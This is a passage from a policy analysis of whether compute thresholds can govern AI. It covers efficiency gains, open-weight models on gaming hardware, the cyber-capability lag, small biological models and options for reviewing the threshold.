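The rates in the bottom rows are hard to believe as long-run trends. Epoch AI notes that even 10 times a year would mean a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and don't differ that much in design. But the rates in the middle rows are still high enough to be a concern. If a rule covers sites above 1,000 H100s, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could fit into a 90-day run below the line in about 3.2 years at the slowest rate and 1.9 years at 6 times a year.

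Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older components put back in to measure how much each improvement helped. Earlier research had found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but the changes they tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold at small scale. The largest, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer used today, cut the compute needed 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. They conclude that the biggest developers have gained the most from better algorithms.

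That only slightly strengthens the case for a rule on large sites. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the lowest threshold in any of the treaty proposals. They also didn't test better data or distillation, which probably help small developers a good deal.

### Running a model, training it and serving millions

People can already run models at home that are more capable than any that existed a few years ago. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) as good as the best models in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B correctly answered 74% of a set of hard science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

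The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The conversation and other software take up about 9 of its 32 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 40 billion weights at 4 bits each. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning needs more memory for the conversation, which would leave room for roughly 25 billion.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three of its measures but 12 months on the fourth, in which people vote between two models' answers. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, included no newer measurement for gaming cards.

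In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* earlier found a gap of three months and 7 points, so open models have recently fallen slightly further behind.

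The gap in hacking appears to have narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found it 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that its successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had a general score of 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60.

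The largest open models don't fit on one gaming card. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need five H100s or 12 RTX 5090s just to hold its weights at 4 bits. The 12 cards would cost nearly $30,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a criminal group.

Training takes far more computing than running a copy. A high-end gaming card has about a third of an H100's speed, so performing 10^24 FLOP on one would take:

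10^24 ÷ (0.33 × 10^15 × 0.40) ≈ 7.6 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 240 years

Serving many users also takes a data centre. At OpenAI's ratio of inference hardware to users at the end of 2025, a service with 10 million users would need about 8,500 H100-equivalents. A rule on large sites can therefore still cover most commercial services and most training of large models. It can't stop someone from running a few copies of a model that is already public, and a few copies may be enough for fraud or a cyberattack.

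### Small models that are dangerous anyway

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug discovery company described changing a program that normally looks for harmless medicines so that it looked for poisons. Running on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and some molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and making a weapon takes much more than a chemical formula, but no rule on large data centres would have applied to the server they used.

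Some biological models are larger. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, or a month on 1,000 H100s. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can do that much computing in three days, and 16 can do it in six months. Biological models help people design proteins and study disease, so most of the work below the line is useful.

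A rule on large data centres misses these models by design. A regulator trying to catch them through their hardware would have to cover ordinary university clusters, and would still miss the poison search. Other controls fit the problem better. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, whatever computer the customer used. Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model from 2025, left out viruses that infect animals and plants, though someone with the weights and suitable data could try to train the model on those viruses later.

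### Whether a compute threshold still makes sense

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor way to identify risk because the relationship between compute and capability changes quickly and many smaller models outperform larger ones. Newer figures support her argument. Epoch AI estimates that the open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in January 2026 than Grok 4 had six months earlier, with about 1/86 of the training compute. This is an extreme case, since GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with far less compute, and Epoch AI marks its figure for Grok 4 as speculative.

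Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in the same year, but only as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it, but can't test its abilities until it exists. They would use the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and then use tests to decide what safety measures the developer has to take.

This is a good defence of a reporting rule, which can miss some models as long as it catches those at the frontier. It doesn't help a treaty that bans training above a limit on the grounds that anything larger might be catastrophic. Such a treaty has to set the limit at the right level, which keeps falling as capable models need less compute.

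Another reply is that models trained with little compute depend on models trained with much more. A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that the consequences for governance are less serious if developers make efficient models mostly by distilling larger ones. Somebody would first have to train the larger model, and a rule on large data centres could delay or prevent that. The commenter admitted that distillation may not explain DeepSeek-V3.2. Nobody has measured how much efficient models rely on distillation to catch up, and the argument no longer applies once the larger model is available to distil.

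### Choices at a review

| Choice | What would show that it is due | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the line | Testers find a dangerous ability in a model trained below it | Many more owners, at sites that are harder to find |
| Raise the line | Most newly covered models are weaker than ones anyone can download | Developers behind the frontier drop out |
| Regulate by capability | Models with very different training compute keep getting similar test results | Tests come only after training |
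| Regulate by company spending | Large developers fall below the line by becoming more efficient | Small developers with strong models stay outside |
| Prepare defences | A frontier model shows a dangerous ability for the first time | The work has to finish within months |

Lowering the line keeps the same ability under control, but the line soon becomes hard to enforce. A line of about 800 H100s keeps a training run of 10^25 FLOP from finishing within a year. If the required compute fell sixfold each year, that line would have to drop to about 22 H100s within two years, close to the level that Scher and colleagues propose for a treaty. Sites of that size are very hard to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the line fell far enough, simpler chips might be sufficient, and someone could make those in a secret factory. They suggest studying whether research bans could slow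 the fall in required compute, but nobody has yet estimated how much the bans would slow it, and they would restrict a great deal of harmless science.

Raising the line makes sense for a register meant to track the frontier. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was typical of the largest runs in 2025 and such runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest in 2027 would take about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer using 1% of that compute would be over a line of 10^26. The regulator could instead set the line at a fraction of the largest reported run, for example a tenth, which would keep the number of covered developers small. But an ability that worried the regulator in 2025 would be just as dangerous in 2027, and more developers could then reach it without reporting anything.

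Capability tests measure the danger more directly than compute does. The EU AI Act already uses both, because the European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above that threshold. But tests can't replace a compute threshold for data centres, because inspectors need to know which sites to inspect before a model exists, and a developer could try to hide what its model can do.

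A rule based on company spending would keep covering a rich developer however efficient its training became. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach by reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a spending rule could miss developers that build capable models on smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, makes GLM-5.3, the strongest open model at hacking in Epoch AI's October ranking. A threshold set at a tenth of Anthropic's spending would have missed Z.ai.

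The remaining choice is to accept that abilities will spread. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that the developers with the most compute will usually discover dangerous abilities first, which gives everyone else time to prepare. If a closed model first showed a dangerous hacking ability in January 2027 and the lags stayed as they were in 2026, an open model would have it between May and August 2027. A model that runs on a gaming card might have it between July 2027 and January 2028, or somewhat later if Epoch AI's caveat about benchmarks is right.

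That is very little time for a hospital to replace old software. AISI warns that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In a test Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Software makers would have to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

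Open models can also help defenders. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, from The Next Web, reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. A critic in the same article replies that a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The article adds that the White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open models, so its reviewers might not look at a model that can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

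The compute that a capable model needs would fall threefold between yearly reviews on the slowest estimate, and sixteenfold on MIRI's median. Legislators could avoid the delays that Congress built into the computer export limits of the 1990s by letting the regulator move the line within fixed bounds. They could also require an extra review whenever testers find a dangerous ability in a model below the line. The lower bound matters most, because without one, a series of small, reasonable reductions could eventually bring home computers under the rule.
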